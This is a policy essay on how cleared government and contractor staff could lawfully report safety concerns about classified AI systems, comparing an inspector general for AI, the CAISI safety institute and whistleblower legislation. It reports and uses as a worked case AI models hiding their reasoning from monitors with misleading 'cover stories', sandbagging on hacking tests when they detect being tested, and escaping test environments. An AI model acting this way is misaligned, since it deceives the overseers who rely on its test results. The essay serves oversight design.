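# Protected channels for cleared staff to report AI safety concerns

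## What a reporting channel for classified AI work has to do

Some government work on artificial intelligence is secret, and the people who do it include government employees, contractors and, increasingly, employees of AI companies. If one of them concludes that a system is dangerous, they may not be able to report it to a regulator, a lawyer, a member of Congress or a newspaper, because telling someone who lacks the right approval can be a crime. A protected channel gives them a lawful way to report the danger. It needs a recipient who is allowed to hear the secret, a secure way to reach that recipient, and protection from punishment for the person who uses it.

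There are four main candidates for such a channel in the United States. The first is an inspector general for AI, a watchdog inside a government department who investigates the department and reports to both its head and Congress. The second is a government AI safety institute, a public body that tests advanced models. The third is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a Senate bill of May 2025 that would work through employment law. The fourth is a dissent process inside the AI project, with a board to hear objections. Comparing them requires some knowledge of what the secrecy rules forbid, whom they bind, and what a channel needs before a cautious person would trust it.

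### Clearances, access lists and leaks

The United States has three levels of classified information, which are confidential, secret and top secret, according to the German broadcaster DW. The level depends on how much harm to national security officials expect from disclosure: damage for confidential, serious damage for secret, and exceptionally grave damage for top secret. A security clearance is the government's finding, after a background investigation, that it can trust a person with information up to a given level. People can't apply for a clearance out of personal interest. Company employees get one because a government contract requires it, and they often lose their jobs if the government withdraws it.

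Under Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, a person may see classified information only with a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need to know, meaning that the person requires the particular information for official work. Two engineers on different projects may not share notes just because both hold top secret clearances. Officials create special access programs when they think the normal rules for a secrecy level give too little protection, and only people on an approved list may learn what a program contains. For someone with a concern to report, the list can matter more than the clearance, since an investigator may hold a top secret clearance and still not be on it.

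Staff must also handle the most sensitive material in secure facilities, which are rooms or whole buildings with controlled entry, where phones are banned and computers have no connection to the public internet. An engineer there cannot simply forward a test log to a trusted outsider. Secrecy rules also cover notes written from memory at home, because they apply to the information itself.

An authorized disclosure passes classified information, by a secure method, to someone the law allows to receive it. An engineer makes one by describing a model's hacking skills, face to face in a secure room, to a cleared investigator who has a need to know. Emailing the investigator the same information from a personal account breaks the rules because the method isn't secure. Telling a reporter is a leak, which can bring up to ten years in prison under the Espionage Act, and American courts have not accepted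 good intentions as a defense.

### How far AI company staff already work behind the line

Until 2026, these rules mostly concerned soldiers, spies and weapons contractors. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), cleared OpenAI engineers now help the government use the company's models in classified settings, with cleared safety and alignment researchers "in the loop". (Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend.) These researchers' job is to notice faults, so they are among the people most likely to have something to report.

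The War Department, as the Defense Department now calls itself, later announced agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Neither announcement says how many employees are cleared, so the size of the group is unknown, but official policy is increasing it. GovExec (2026) reported that a national security memorandum of June 2026 called on agencies such as the FBI to build "deep, proactive" relationships with AI companies so that new models reach security staff faster. According to ETO AGORA's summary, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*, the defense act for fiscal year 2026 extends the intelligence agencies' AI policies to publicly available models that they host in classified environments, and requires testing standards and secure places to evaluate models.

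Most of this is deployment, where a company makes a finished model available to officials. Training a model on classified data would go further. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* relays an MIT Technology Review report that the Pentagon wants to train copies of companies' models on such data in secure data centers. The department would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would get clearance to see it only in rare cases. This would limit the number of people who could leak, but it would also mean that fewer people could notice a problem and that those who did would have hardly anyone to consult.

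Company staff also encounter classified work through government testing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US AI safety institute within the standards agency NIST, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. The agreements support testing in classified environments, though NIST did not say how much of the testing happens there. The public may now see less of this work. A June letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) addressed reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models, the most capable ones.

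That letter came shortly after an executive order classified part of the government's testing. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), signed on June 2 as Executive Order 14409, gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance.

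Developers give the government access to their models voluntarily, but they cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment, and officials may or may not tell them the result (Breaking Defense, 2026). The order also subjects the government's access to "insider-risk" and nondisclosure requirements, which is reasonable for models that could help hackers. However, it gives people inside the process no way to report concerns about it.

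It is hard to judge how far this has progressed. In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, wanted access to "all the models", but Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) cautioned that his remarks did not establish that the voluntary program was fully operational. By December, VandeHei's *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026) described something stricter, "like a secret regulatory regime". It reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei does not attribute this to any named official, so the details call for some caution. If the account is roughly right, important judgments about model safety already happen where most of a company's own staff cannot see them.

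The NSA is weighing whether to require clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have already paused such research at the agency's request. Reuters could not determine whether the proposals would become formal requirements, or which agency would enforce them. A researcher who today risks losing a job or being sued for talking about a finding could risk prosecution if the government classified that finding.

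### What insiders fear, and a case to test the routes

There is good evidence that people inside the companies have safety concerns. More than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates spoke to Mills (2026) for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. They said that researchers had found some unreleased models difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Employees also told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

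The companies dispute part of this picture. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it may "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". The article is evidence that employees are worried, but it does not show that anyone tried to report a danger and failed. It is also mostly about commercial work. These employees could take their fears to a journalist at the risk of their careers, whereas a cleared engineer who did the same about a classified system would risk prison.

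Such an engineer might find that a model is misleading the people who check it. Researchers have long monitored models by reading the reasoning they write out before answering. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden that reasoning or produced a misleading "cover story" for the people checking it. A model that can hide an ability by performing badly on purpose has a different fault, but its test results are just as unreliable.

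Suppose an engineer at an AI company is helping to train a new model under a classified government contract, inside a special access program. The engineer finds that the model does poorly on tests of its hacking ability when there are signs that it is being tested, and far better on equivalent tasks without those signs. The official results therefore understate what the model can do. The engineer takes the logs to the project director, who reads them, disagrees about what they mean, and orders training to continue.

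The director may have decent reasons. The effect could just be a result of how the engineer worded the tasks, and a delay might help a rival state. As far as the engineer can tell, the director has broken no law. The logs are classified, and the company's safety team and lawyers are not on the access list. Even asking them for advice would be an unauthorized disclosure if the question revealed the facts.

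### The five parts of a channel

A channel that could help this engineer needs rules on what a person may report, who receives the report, how it is sent, what protects the sender, and what the recipient must do. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) offers the most developed thinking on several of these. It analyzes how the US government might run a single project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive tasks. No such project is publicly known to exist, but smaller classified projects have much the same reporting problem.

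The rules on what a person may report could determine whether the engineer in the hypothetical case can use a channel at all. A channel limited to violations of law would exclude the engineer's concern. Many whistleblower rules also cover dangers, but their wording can be hard to satisfy. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests broadening one existing standard, a "substantial and specific danger", to cover a reasonable belief that disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. The engineer could probably meet the broader standard, but it is doubtful that they could meet the existing one, since the logs show that the tests are unreliable without showing what harm will follow. For routine reporting, Hastings-Woodhouse would have technical teams report at regular intervals, whenever the computing power behind a model grows by a set amount, and whenever the model shows an ability on a list drawn up beforehand.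 The threshold for reporting would be well below the threshold for stopping work, so that leaders hear of a problem while they still have time to consider it.

The recipient needs a clearance, a place on the access list, and enough technical knowledge to read the logs. Few people outside a project will have all three. Hastings-Woodhouse would send reports of dangerous capabilities to project leadership (a board and nominated executive branch officials), an internal audit team and a team that monitors risk. Recipients this close to the work can understand it quickly, but they may not be independent enough. Adding outsiders increases the security risk, because each one could leak information or become a target for a foreign service.

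Warnings about AI could travel through an adapted version of CRITIC, a system the government has had since 1959 for sending urgent intelligence to the president and other top officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one, according to a declassified history that Hastings-Woodhouse cites. Under the 1979 arrangement, the most detailed on public record, any government official could write a message, but only the NSA could transmit it to its final destination. This is sensible for security and speed, but it also means that a single office could hold a message back, which would be a problem if the message concerned a project in which that office had a stake.

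The engineer needs protection from more than dismissal. The employer could reassign the engineer, the government could suspend the clearance, and either might cite an unrelated reason. The engineer also needs assurance that the report itself will not count as a leak. Anonymity offers limited protection, because if four people ran the tests, the director will have a short list of suspects as soon as anyone asks about the tests.

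The recipient also needs a duty to acknowledge the report, examine the evidence and reply by a deadline. Otherwise a busy office can let the report sit, and the engineer can't tell whether anyone has read it. A lack of response is especially hard on cleared staff because they can't lawfully go to the press next.

### Three questions for every route

The four routes differ mainly in who receives the report, who can stop it on the way, and what the recipient can order.

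Choosing who receives a report involves both the access list and the recipient's place in the hierarchy. An official who answers to the project's leaders is a different kind of recipient from one who answers to Congress, even if both have the same clearance and read the same logs.

Officials can usually stop a report without forbidding it. A security office can take weeks to approve sending it, or an official can decide that the complaint falls outside a legal category. Sometimes the process needs the cooperation of the person the complaint is about, as with a 2025 complaint about the Director of National Intelligence that took months to reach Congress.

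The recipient's authority to give orders gets less attention than the other two, but it is probably the most important in the hypothetical case. There, the director has already seen the logs and rejected the concern, so a recipient who can only forward it or ask the director to reconsider sends it back to the same person. Much of the design work on reporting assumes that leaders lack information. Hastings-Woodhouse, for instance, treats timely notice to project leadership as a key priority, which is right when only the technical staff have seen the danger.

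A recipient's powers could range from demanding documents, to ordering new tests by people outside the project, to telling someone who controls the budget, to halting training. The power to investigate is valuable when the facts are in dispute. But an investigation takes months, and unless someone can order a pause, training will continue and the model may be finished and in use before the findings arrive.

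The case against giving any recipient the power to stop work is serious. The engineer may be wrong, a project that halts at every objection will not get far, and a hostile insider could use false alarms as sabotage. These are reasons for a high standard of proof, a short pause with a fixed end, and a recipient who can tell a real effect from a badly worded test. They are weaker reasons to leave the decision with the director, who would then be judging an appeal against their own order.

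## The case for a cleared inspector general for AI

An engineer whose project director has rejected a warning needs someone outside the project to review the evidence. The US government already employs inspectors general to do roughly this. Of these, the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community has the broadest view of secret intelligence work. That inspector general works within the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), whose director oversees the 18 US intelligence agencies.

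Nobody seems to have drafted a proposal for an inspector general dedicated to AI. The two intelligence bills that congressional committees wrote in 2026 come close. According to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026), the House bill would write a chief AI officer for the intelligence agencies into law, but that officer would advise the Director and lead the adoption of AI rather than investigate it. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) lists eleven AI provisions, on matters such as labeling AI output used in targeting, but none gives staff a place to report a dangerous system. Anyone who wants an AI inspector general therefore has to put one together from existing law, which supplies more of the parts than one might expect.

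### Powers that inspectors general already have

The main advantage of a cleared inspector general is access. The U.S. Code's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* section lets the inspector general question any employee of an intelligence agency or its contractors, which would include an AI company's cleared staff. The office also has direct access to all records and materials about the programs it oversees. An agency can't refuse just because the material is highly classified or the program has its own access list. People who don't cooperate can lose their jobs, and a contractor can lose its contract. The inspector general can also subpoena documents from private companies and, after reasonable notice, enter any site that an intelligence agency occupies.

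In the hypothetical case, the engineer can't lawfully take the logs out of the building, and the project director doesn't want to share them. An inspector general could go in and get them, along with the results of other tests that the engineer never saw. The office's staff must already hold clearances suited to their work, so it wouldn't need to build a new cleared workforce, which is an advantage over a body that has mostly worked in the open.

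The U.S. Congress's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025* (2025) confirms that a person may disclose classified information to an intelligence inspector general by following the government's security rules, even if that person had no right to see the information. Such a disclosure doesn't violate a nondisclosure agreement or the secrecy laws. The protection covers only the disclosure itself, so an engineer who took the logs home in order to report them would still have broken the rules on removing classified material.

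On paper, the office is fairly independent. The president appoints the inspector general with the Senate's consent. Only the president can remove the inspector general, and must first give the congressional intelligence committees 30 days' notice and detailed reasons. The office also has its own budget account. But the inspector general works under the Director's general supervision, and the Director can halt an inquiry on national security grounds.

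The House bill would add law enforcement powers, which the inspectors general of cabinet departments already have. Christopher Fox, the current intelligence community inspector general, argued in June 2026 that an office with such powers could have been a "missing institutional safeguard" in earlier intelligence scandals, in part by preserving evidence and protecting whistleblowers. The powers would help if someone deleted the engineer's logs, but would add little to a dispute in which nobody has committed a crime.

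### How a complaint reaches Congress

Intelligence staff who want Congress to hear a serious complaint use the urgent concern procedure. Under the current text, in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title, it works as follows:

1. An employee of an intelligence agency, or of one of its contractors, gives the complaint to the inspector general in writing. The inspector general must help the person do this, and must make a written record if the person can only complain orally.
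2. Once the complainant confirms that they intend to report to Congress, the inspector general has 14 calendar days to decide whether the complaint appears credible. The inspector general then sends the Director that decision and the complaint.
3. The Director has seven calendar days to forward both to the House and Senate intelligence committees, and may add comments.
4. If the inspector general does not find the complaint credible, or does not pass it on accurately, the complainant may go to the committees directly. The complainant must first send the Director, through the inspector general, a statement of the complaint and notice of this intention. They must then obtain and follow the Director's security guidance, which is official direction on how to contact the committees without mishandling secrets.

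The inspector general must tell the complainant about each action within three days. Meanwhile, the complainant may tell a committee member or staffer that they have filed a complaint and on what date, but not what it contains. This lets a committee start asking where the complaint is.

Until the end of 2024, the 14-day period started when the inspector general received the complaint, and an ODNI guide to filing gives that older rule. It now starts when the person who filed confirms the intention to go to Congress. This could help in an AI case, because the engineer could file, give investigators a few weeks to collect the logs and check the tests, and only then confirm. But the inspector general has no deadline until the engineer confirms.

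A bigger weakness is that the Director has no deadline for giving security guidance. The 2025 complaint about the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, shows how much this matters. Whistleblower Aid's *Response to February 7, 2026 Correspondence Received February 9, 2026* (2026), a letter from the complainant's lawyers, sets out the dates. The complainant finished filing on May 21, 2025. Fourteen days later, on June 4, the acting inspector general concluded that the allegations would be an urgent concern if true, but could not determine whether they appeared credible. The complainant learned this on June 6 and gave notice that day of wanting to contact the committees. The inspector general's office asked for security guidance the same day and repeated the request at least monthly.

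Eight months later, the complainant had received no guidance. ODNI's general counsel argued, in a reply quoted by Whistleblower Aid, that the statute sets no deadline for providing guidance in such cases. The complainant's lawyers conceded that this might be technically correct. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Warner (2026), the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees told Gabbard that the Director must provide guidance even when the inspector general has not found a complaint credible. They understood that the complainant still had none as of February 24.

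The lawyers' account comes from one side, but the Director's office did not claim to have given the guidance. The problem is also older than this dispute. In September 2019, Atkinson (2019), then the inspector general, told the House committee about continuing efforts to get directions from a different Director for a different complainant. Whistleblower Aid threatened to sue over the missing guidance, but courts may not be much help, since the statute rules out judicial review of actions that the Director or inspector general takes under the procedure.

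The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which the committee sent to the full Senate in May, would require security guidance within seven days of a complainant's notice. According to the committee, the inspector general would have to provide it. This would close the gap in the deadlines, and complainants would no longer have to wait for the official whose agency the complaint concerns. It is probably the most useful single change available to anyone designing an AI channel, but the bill had not become law when the committee published its report in August.

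### The seven-day letter

An inspector general can also alert Congress when no complainant wants to. The U.S. Code requires the inspector general to report immediately to the Director any "particularly serious or flagrant problems, abuses, or deficiencies" in the Director's programs. The Director must then send the report to the intelligence committees within seven calendar days, with any comments. Such a report is usually called a seven-day letter.

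The engineer might well prefer this. The letter comes from the inspector general, so it can present the evidence without identifying the engineer, and nobody has to decide first whether a complaint is an urgent concern. It could also be faster. If investigators became convinced of the problem three days after seeing the logs, the committees could have the letter within another week. But the engineer can't demand a letter, because the inspector general decides whether a problem is serious enough. An office that is unsure of its technical judgment will probably be slow to call an AI problem flagrant.

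The inspector general must report to the committees immediately, without going through the Director, in some cases, such as when an unresolved disagreement with the Director affects the inspector general's work, when the inspector general cannot obtain important documents after trying every alternative, or when an inquiry focuses on an official whom the president or the Director appointed. The last case could cover a senior government official who had approved the project, but probably not a company manager who ran it day to day.

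### When no one has broken the law

A dangerous model can be an urgent concern even if everyone has followed the rules. The definition covers a serious or flagrant "problem" or "deficiency" in the funding, administration or operation of a federal intelligence activity, as well as violations of law. The matter must concern national security and must not be a difference of opinion about public policy. A model whose official test results understate its hacking ability is a deficiency in the ordinary sense, and it would clearly matter to national security.

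The requirement of an intelligence activity is harder to satisfy. If the engineer's company is training the model for the NSA, the work probably qualifies. If the War Department wants the same model to plan supply routes, the work probably doesn't qualify, even if the model is just as dangerous and secret. Many of the people who now put commercial models on the department's classified networks may therefore fall outside the procedure. They can still complain to the Defense Department's inspector general, but these deadlines for reaching the intelligence committees wouldn't apply.

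Government lawyers have used this requirement to block a complaint before. The Justice Department's *"Urgent Concern" Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (2019) concluded that a complaint about the president's telephone call with a foreign leader was not an urgent concern, because the call did not concern an intelligence activity under the Director's authority, and that the Director did not have to forward it. Congress has since made such a ruling harder by removing the words that tied the definition to the Director's authority and by giving inspectors general the sole authority within the executive branch to decide what is an urgent concern. The Congressional Research Service (2021) traces the second change to the intelligence act for fiscal year 2022.

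The project director is likely to call the whole dispute a difference of opinion. Part of it is, because reasonable people disagree on the policy question of whether the country should accept the risk of continuing. But whether the model scores higher when there are no signs of a test is a factual question. A complaint that sticks to the test results and decision-makers' reliance on them has a much better chance than one that asks Congress to stop the training.

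The definition of an urgent concern also includes making a false statement to Congress about an intelligence activity, or deliberately withholding a material fact about one. If project leadership gave the committees the official scores and deliberately left out the logs, that alone could qualify. The Senate bill would make this situation more likely, because the Director would have to report novel uses of AI to the committees before the agencies deploy them.

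Whether a complaint counts as an urgent concern can depend on who holds the office. According to Whistleblower Aid, Fox told the committees in February 2026 that he would not have classed the 2025 complaint as an urgent concern, but had to respect his predecessor's decision. If two inspectors general can disagree about the same complaint, an engineer can't be confident how either would classify a new kind of problem with an AI model.

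As a fallback, the engineer can make an ordinary complaint about mismanagement or a "substantial and specific danger" to public health and safety, which an inspector general may also investigate. Mismanagement might fit quite well, since the complaint would be that leaders kept relying on tests after learning that they were unreliable. This type of complaint doesn't itself give the engineer a right to go to Congress, but it can lead to an investigation, and a seven-day letter could follow from the findings.

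### Auditors and a technical dispute

Inspectors general have already examined classified AI programs. The closest precedent is the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Joint Evaluation of the National Security Agency's Integration of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). The report is classified and the public notice gives no findings, although it points to a copy in the office's freedom of information reading room. Earlier that year, the same office reviewed how officials monitored and managed contracts for Project Maven, a military program that uses AI to find objects in drone footage. These reviews are good evidence that inspectors general can gain access to such programs, but weaker evidence that they can tell whether a model is hiding what it can do.

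A semiannual report from the intelligence community's own inspector general raised concerns about the oversight of AI projects and about how inspectors general can keep up with the technology, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. The U.S. Code's criteria for choosing an inspector general don't help much, because they cover experience in intelligence or national security and ability in accounting, financial analysis, law, management analysis, public administration or investigations, but not computer science.

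On the other hand, the inspector general doesn't have to settle the dispute alone or completely. Within the 14 days, the inspector general only has to decide whether the complaint *appears* credible. Investigators could first confirm that the logs are genuine and complete, then have a specialist run a sample of the tasks with and without the signs that suggest a test, keeping the wording the same. This would directly check the director's alternative explanation, that the engineer's wording caused the effect. A competent team with access to the model might need only a few days.

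Finding the team would be difficult. The inspector general may hire outside experts, but their daily pay can't exceed the rate for the top grade of the ordinary civil service scale, which is far below what AI companies pay. The office can avoid this cap by contracting with private firms and other public agencies, so it could in principle bring in testers from CAISI. The testers would need clearances and a place on the project's access list. They are unlikely to get either within 14 days of a complaint, so the inspector general would have to arrange both before anyone complained.

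The law also doesn't clearly give the inspector general a right to test models. It grants access to "records" and "other materials", language that Congress wrote with documents in mind. Testing a model means running it, which takes computing time, technical support and probably the cooperation of the people whose work is in question. A project director could hand over every log and still maintain that access to records doesn't include running the model. A law setting up an AI inspector general should give the office an explicit right to do so, including with versions saved earlier in training.

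An inspector general can dismiss weak complaints, which should ease the worry that every argument between researchers will become a federal investigation. Researchers on AI projects often disagree about test results, and most of these disagreements are not dangerous. A technically skilled office is safer for the project than an unskilled one because auditors who can't read the logs have to either trust the project director or treat every complaint as alarming.

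### One office or a unit in each

An AI inspector general could be a new office covering all classified AI work or a specialist unit inside each existing inspector general's office. The best argument for a single office is that few people can judge these disputes, and spreading those people across many agencies would leave each agency with hardly any. Several agencies may also use the same company's model. A single office could notice that a fault at the NSA had turned up elsewhere, whereas separate units might each treat it as an isolated problem. Company staff would have one place to report concerns, and Congress could give the office authority over military and other AI work that isn't an intelligence activity.

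Staff currently have to choose which inspector general to approach. Under the U.S. Code's *Additional provisions with respect to Inspectors General of the intelligence community*, a contractor's employee working for the NSA may take an urgent concern to the Defense Department's inspector general or to the intelligence community's. The NSA also has its own inspector general, who must pass such a complaint to the Defense Department's within seven days. The rules on who may complain also differ slightly, so an engineer who had already quit might need a lawyer to choose the right office. The provisions for the defense agencies expressly include former contractors, while the equivalent passage for the intelligence community's inspector general mentions only former employees.

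A new office would not remove these overlaps and might add another. According to ODNI, inspectors general now settle overlapping jurisdiction in a joint forum, which has no authority over its members. If they can't agree on a dispute involving the intelligence community's inspector general, the matter goes to the Director and the head of the department concerned. A dispute over who should investigate an AI project could therefore be decided by the officials responsible for the project. Congress could avoid this by giving the AI office priority in AI cases, though other inspectors general would probably resist.

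Concentrating oversight in a single office has risks. The office would hold detailed knowledge of the weaknesses of every secret AI system, making it a prime target for foreign intelligence services. A president could also neutralize it more easily, by replacing only one person. Units in existing offices limit both problems, and their staff already know how their agencies buy and run technology.

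The intelligence community's inspector general could appoint an assistant inspector general for AI now, without an act of Congress, because the office may add whatever assistant inspectors general it needs, subject to the Director's policies. That person could assemble a small cleared team and lend it to other inspectors general when they receive technical complaints. This looks like the better starting point while classified AI work remains scattered across agencies and contracts. A single office would make more sense if the government ever gathered that work into one large project. Even then, only a new law could extend the urgent concern procedure to projects that are not intelligence activities.

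### The engineer's complaint, day by day

Suppose the engineer's company is training its model for the NSA, and the engineer decides to report to the intelligence community's inspector general. The engineer would start by filing a short statement with no program details, because they can't be sure who will read it. According to Whistleblower Aid, the 2025 complainant did this with a one-page narrative that left out the most restricted information, although ODNI's general counsel disputes that account. Investigators then told the complainant where and how to submit the rest.

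The engineer would next meet an investigator in a secure room and explain which logs to collect and what they appear to show. The investigator would then obtain them from the project. By then the project director would know that someone had complained. The law forbids reprisals and generally bars the inspector general from revealing a complainant's name without consent, but the director could probably still guess who it was.

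The 14 days begin when the engineer confirms that they intend to report to Congress. If the inspector general has technical help ready, they could well find that the complaint appears credible, and the committees should have that finding by day 21. This is fast for a government investigation, and might well be soon enough if the training run lasts for months. If the inspector general can't tell whether the effect is real, the engineer still has the right to contact the committees, but must first wait for security guidance that may not come.

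The committees could receive less than the engineer hopes. The 2025 complaint went first to the Gang of Eight (the party leaders of both houses and the senior members of both intelligence committees). The inspector general delivered it by hand, and the members had to read it and return it without taking notes. Politicians can follow a complaint about an official's conduct under those conditions, but they could not do much with several hundred pages of test logs. A technical complaint would therefore need a plain assessment from the inspector general attached.

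Training would continue during an investigation. An inspector general can recommend corrective action and report on whether anyone has taken it, but can't order the project to stop or even to repeat a test. Congress could give a new AI office the power to impose a short pause while it checked the evidence. The objection is that an inspector general who decides when training stops becomes partly responsible for how the project turns out, and will find it harder to investigate those decisions impartially. Congress might avoid most of this problem by only letting the inspector general require the project to preserve the current version of the model and allow outsiders to test it. Someone above the project director would still decide whether to halt training.

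## The case for reporting to a government AI safety institute

An inspector general who obtained the engineer's logs would probably have to ask someone else to interpret them, and CAISI would be one of the first places to ask. The engineer could skip that step by reporting to CAISI directly. Because an AI safety institute's staff test advanced models, they are more likely than an auditor or a member of Congress to see why the logs matter and to notice if the engineer has made a mistake.

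### What a technical recipient can do

Experienced evaluators could settle much of the dispute between the engineer and the director by giving the model the same hacking tasks, in several wordings, with and without signs that it is being tested. Suppose the model solved 60 percent of 200 tasks without those signs and 30 percent of 200 tasks with them. The standard error of that gap (roughly, how much it would vary by luck) is just under five percentage points. The 30-point gap is about six times that, so luck is not a plausible explanation.

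The statistics are easier than working out what the model might be reacting to. It might be something the engineer never considered, such as tidy file names or a target that is suspiciously easy to break into. Someone who has run many of these tests will think of more such possibilities and know which ones the engineer needs to rule out before anyone should worry.

CAISI has some relevant experience beyond the evaluations it runs for developers. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with the center, whose answers could help with either legitimate or harmful work. Scale tested about 30 advanced models and found that they usually answered even when they had recognized a possible misuse. It also withheld the questions from the public, since models can learn the answers to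 widely distributed tests. The project gave CAISI useful practice, but Scale seems to have done much of the work, and testing how models answer chemistry questions is very different from detecting a model that hides its capabilities.

An institute's experts could also seek out concerns instead of waiting for complaints. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) imagine a company whose new model is rapidly speeding up its own research. Some employees fear for national security but don't know whom to contact or when officials would take them seriously. Wasil and colleagues recommend that a body such as the AI safety institute regularly interview employees at leading AI companies. They also recommend a hotline staffed by people trained to recognize AI emergencies, and auditors stationed inside companies, like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants.

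Regular interviews would suit classified projects particularly well. If an institute interviewed every researcher every two months, the engineer could mention the logs without asking for a meeting, and the director would find it harder to work out who had complained. The government would also have to clear the interviewers and add them to the access list before any dispute began, when project leadership has less reason to object.

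### The argument for a reporting office

Staff who are protected from dismissal still need somewhere to report their concerns. In *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, the Institute for Law & AI argues that any federal bill should also create a formal reporting process, such as a hotline or a government office that receives warnings, processes them and perhaps responds. Federal laws on rail and truck safety offer a precedent, since they direct an agency to write rules for how workers report security problems.

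A designated office would give worried staff an obvious place to start and some assurance that their warning would reach officials who could understand it and respond. The Institute for Law & AI also expects it to ease companies' fears about trade secrets, particularly if the office were the only legally protected route. That restriction might win over companies, but it would be bad for cleared staff, who would have nobody else they could lawfully tell if the office ignored their warning.

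The Institute for Law & AI would prefer an agency with experience handling sensitive information about AI security. It suggested the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, because the bureau was responsible for collecting reports that the Biden administration required from AI developers. The suggestion depended on those requirements continuing in some form, and President Trump revoked the executive order behind them in January 2025. The case for choosing that bureau is therefore weak now, but it still makes sense to look for an agency with that kind of experience.

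In late 2026 the same criterion would point to CAISI or the NSA. The NSA has far more experience with secrets and already runs classified tests of models' hacking skills, but it may be the customer for the model the engineer is worried about. CAISI is in a different department from both the NSA and the military, which gives it some distance from most classified projects.

People who report to such an office would need legal protection. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) conclude in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that it is unclear whether current law would protect an employee who warns a government body that a model could break out of its test environment. The Institute for Law & AI favors extending protection to contractors and outside testers. This matters in a classified project, where several companies may share the work and the person who spots a fault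 may not work for the developer.

### From an incident hub to a presidential adviser

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, has published two proposals that would each supply part of such an office. The earlier one, *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), proposes a voluntary national hub for reports of AI incidents, probably run by NIST and costing $10 million to $25 million a year. Companies, researchers and members of the public could report to it. The hub would cover situations likely to cause harm as well as past harm, so the engineer's finding would qualify even if nobody had broken a law. People could give their names to the hub's staff and remain anonymous to everyone else.

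The proposal draws on the aviation safety reporting system that NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration. NASA doesn't enforce aviation rules, so people have less reason to fear that a report will lead to a penalty. Croxton and colleagues think NIST could earn similar trust because it works with companies and doesn't regulate them. This makes sense for a company reporting its own mistake, but the engineer's problem is that the project director already knows about the logs and has decided to carry on. A recipient with no power over the project might get more reports, but it could do less to address the engineer's concern.

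Secrecy would also require changes to the design. The hub's staff could investigate credible threats and share them with the leaders of several departments, including Defense. If that department ran the project, the warning could go to an official who had approved the project. The hub would also give contributors access to some of its data, so classified reports would need a separate system with its own staff and access rules.

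Another idea from 2024 came from computer security, where people who find a software flaw often tell the maker privately before they publish. For AI, a government coordinator would receive evidence of dangerous abilities from developers and outside researchers, then alert the agencies best placed to prepare defenses. If a model turned out to be unexpectedly good at attacking power grids, for example, officials could help utilities fix weaknesses before others had the same ability. That would be useful, but it would not settle whether the model's training should continue. A House bill from June 2026 loosely follows this idea. It would require developers of the most advanced models to report their dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

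The Federation of American Scientists' second, much more ambitious proposal, *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, calls for an enlarged center, "CAISI+", whose director would be the principal adviser on AI risks to the president and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy. The director could put AI threats in the president's daily intelligence briefing, call emergency meetings of senior officials, and contact the national security adviser directly. For the engineer, being able to report to this center could be more valuable than a right to reach Congress, because the president, unlike a congressional committee, can order an agency to stop a project.

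The enlarged center would also have somewhere to test secret models. Some tests require a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, and anyone who has the weights can copy the model. The proposal therefore includes a facility with no outside network connection, built to resist attacks by foreign governments. Without adequate security, the center couldn't hold weights safely, which would severely limit what it could test. The facility could be fairly small, since the memo cites an estimate that 128 to 512 advanced chips would be enough, compared with the 16,000 that Meta used to train one of its Llama models.

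The memo estimates that setup would cost $155 million to $275 million and operations $67 million to $155 million a year. CAISI gets $10 million. Most of the increase would pay for things a reporting office needs anyway, such as technical staff and secure computing, but the memo is mainly about testing and emergency warnings. It lists an incident reporting system and the power to demand documents only as possibilities for the White House to study. Someone designing a channel for cleared staff would want to combine the two proposals. If the combined cost is the sum of the two, it would be $77 million to $180 million a year.

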